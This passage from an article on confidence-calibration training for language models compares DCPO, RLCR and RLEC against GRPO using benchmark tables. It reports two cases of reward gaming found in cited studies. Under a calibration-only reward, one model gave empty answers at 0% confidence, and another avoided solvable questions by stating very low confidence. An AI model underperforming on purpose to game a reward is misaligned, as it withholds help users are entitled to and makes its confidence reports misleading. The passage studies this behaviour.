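$$R_c = -\Bigl|\,q - \bigl(\lambda\,\tilde{R}_G + (1-\lambda)\,R\bigr)\Bigr|$$

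Here *R̃<sub>G</sub>* is the share of right answers in the group and *R* is the correctness of this answer. The group's share is a more stable measure of the question's difficulty, and the individual result helps the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers gave the two equal weight (λ = 0.5). If three of eight responses are right, the target is about 69% for each right answer and 19% for each wrong one.

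GRPO then computes separate advantages from the two rewards, *A<sub>r</sub>* for the answer and *A<sub>c</sub>* for the confidence. A mask applies each one only to its own tokens:

$$\frac{1}{|o|}\Bigl[\sum_{j \in \text{answer}} \rho_j A_r + \sum_{j \in \text{confidence}} \rho_j A_c\Bigr]$$

The factor *ρ<sub>j</sub>* compares the token's probability before and after the update, within set limits, and |*o*| is the length of the response. A badly calibrated confidence number can no longer directly penalize the reasoning before it.

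This reward uses absolute distance, which can favor a confidence that differs from the model's true success rate. If the model can't tell which of its eight responses are right, it minimizes the average distance by stating the more common target, 19%, although its true success rate is 37.5%. With a squared penalty, the best answer would be 37.5%. The paper proves that separate training gives correct confidence on average, but the proof assumes a penalty that favors the true success rate, and absolute distance doesn't always do so.

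### The cost on maths and code

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with each method and tested it on MATH-500 and four competition tests. The table has two rows for the same GRPO model, first when it was not asked for its confidence and then when it was. The ECE in the first row is calculated from token probabilities, and in the other rows from stated confidence.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME24 | Average of five tests |
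|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no confidence requested | 90.4%, 0.054 | 42.5%, 0.370 | 60.4%, 0.248 |
| GRPO, confidence requested | 88.0%, 0.105 | 40.0%, 0.515 | 57.4%, 0.372 |
| RLCR | 90.2%, 0.051 | 32.8%, 0.224 | 56.5%, 0.139 |
| DCPO | 90.2%, 0.049 | 41.6%, 0.188 | 60.8%, 0.128 |

The paper's main example of a trade-off is AIME24, where accuracy was 40.0% with GRPO and 32.8% with RLCR. The test has only 30 problems, so the gap amounts to about two problems. On MATH-500, RLCR lost essentially no accuracy relative to GRPO.

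The average loss in accuracy depends on the baseline. RLCR scored 3.9 points below GRPO when GRPO was not required to state its confidence, but only 0.9 points below when it was. In the second comparison, RLCR scored higher on three of the five tests, and its deficit came entirely from AIME24 and AIME25, which have about 30 problems each but together make up two fifths of the average.

Neither baseline is ideal, because the first leaves out a task the other models had to perform and the second requires a model to give a confidence number it wasn't trained to give. A fairer baseline would be a model trained to write a confidence number that earned no reward.

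Results from other models are better evidence that RLCR can lower accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.3% on MATH-500 after GRPO, 28.8% after RLCR and 36.5% after DCPO. The gap between GRPO and RLCR is more than 35 problems, which is harder to attribute to chance. Qwen3-14B averaged 4 to 5 points lower with RLCR than with GRPO over the five tests, and DCPO again matched GRPO. On three code tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 51.4% with GRPO, 48.2% with RLCR and 51.5% with DCPO.

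Ma and colleagues also removed parts of DCPO one at a time. When they stopped separating the two rewards, average accuracy on the maths tests fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and calibration error rose from 0.128 to 0.258. That error is well above RLCR's 0.139, so this version does not represent joint rewards in general well. When they used only the group's share as the target, accuracy hardly changed (60.5%), but calibration error rose to 0.209.

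### How separate the two rewards are

In decoupled training, each token receives only one kind of reward, but the same weights produce both the answer and the confidence. Adjusting those weights to improve the stated confidence can therefore also change how the model reasons. The mask removes one direct source of interference, but only experiments can show whether enough remains to matter.

Damani and colleagues tested the mask by taking an RLVR model that answered 63.0% of HotpotQA questions correctly and training it further with a reward for calibration alone. When this reward applied to the whole response, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and accuracy fell to zero. When the mask limited the reward to the discussion of uncertainty and the confidence number, accuracy was 62.0% on HotpotQA and fell from 53.9% to 52.8% on other tests. The mask prevented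 the collapse despite the shared weights, but calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR.

Separate rewards did not protect accuracy in another comparison. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence first and answer second. Its target was the group's share of right answers. The model trained only on maths, with either a joint reward for the whole response or separate rewards for its two parts:

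| Reward | Maths | Code | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 52.8%, 0.09 | 77.4%, 0.23 | 29.2%, 0.24 |
| Separate | 49.9%, 0.12 | 77.5%, 0.15 | 29.0%, 0.22 |

The joint reward gave higher accuracy and better calibration on maths. Separate rewards mainly improved calibration on code, which the model had not trained on. An important difference from DCPO is that the confidence number here comes before the answer and can influence it. Still, the result is evidence against a general rule that joint rewards always reduce accuracy.

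Li and colleagues also tried training for accuracy first and then for confidence alone. Responses became much shorter, and the model began to avoid questions. It responded to a simple vector problem with a request for more information and a stated confidence of 0.3%. It could presumably still solve such problems, but a model's success rate is easy to predict if it never solves them.

### Factual accuracy when the model must answer

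Maths and code tests are a poor measure of stored facts, since a model can fail them through one bad step in its reasoning. Li and colleagues also tested their maths-trained models on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. With separate rewards, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 28.9%, compared with 31.4% after plain RLVR and 30.7% when the RLVR model had to state its confidence. The smaller models trained with separate rewards also scored about a point lower than plain RLVR, but higher than RLVR models that had to state their confidence.

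RLCR did worse in the same study. After RLCR training on maths, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 25.2% on the two factual tests, compared with 30.1% for the original model. By contrast, Damani and colleagues' maths-trained model averaged slightly higher than the original on these tests. Qwen2.5-7B could have lost factual knowledge, or it could have had an answer-format problem like the one Damani and colleagues corrected with a line in the prompt.

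The broadest check comes from He and colleagues, who compared RLVR, RLCR and their own method, RLEC, which trains a model to decline questions when its chance of being right is below a target set by the user. To see whether either kind of confidence training had damaged the ability to answer, they switched off declining and counted every answer. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on a mixture of maths and HotpotQA. SimpleQA-Verified and AA-Omniscience test factual knowledge, and the last row pools the questions from all eight tests in the paper.

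| Test | 4B: RLVR | 4B: RLCR | 4B: RLEC | 30B: RLVR | 30B: RLCR | 30B: RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 5.2% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 9.4% | 8.9% | 8.3% |
| AA-Omniscience | 13.8% | 15.6% | 14.2% | 18.2% | 19.1% | 20.0% |
| HotpotQA | 69.5% | 66.3% | 67.6% | 68.9% | 66.2% | 66.6% |
| AIME24 | 20.8% | 16.3% | 19.8% | 26.9% | 26.3% | 27.3% |
| All questions | 58.2% | 57.4% | 57.4% | 64.0% | 64.2% | 64.1% |

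At both model sizes, both methods scored slightly below RLVR on one factual test and above it on the other. This would be expected if confidence training left stored knowledge largely intact, although gains on some questions could hide losses on others. RLCR's drop on AIME24 also shrank from 4.6 points in the smaller model to 0.6 in the larger one. The largest consistent drop in the table was 1.9 to 3.2 points on HotpotQA. That test supplies the relevant documents, so forgotten facts are an unlikely cause.
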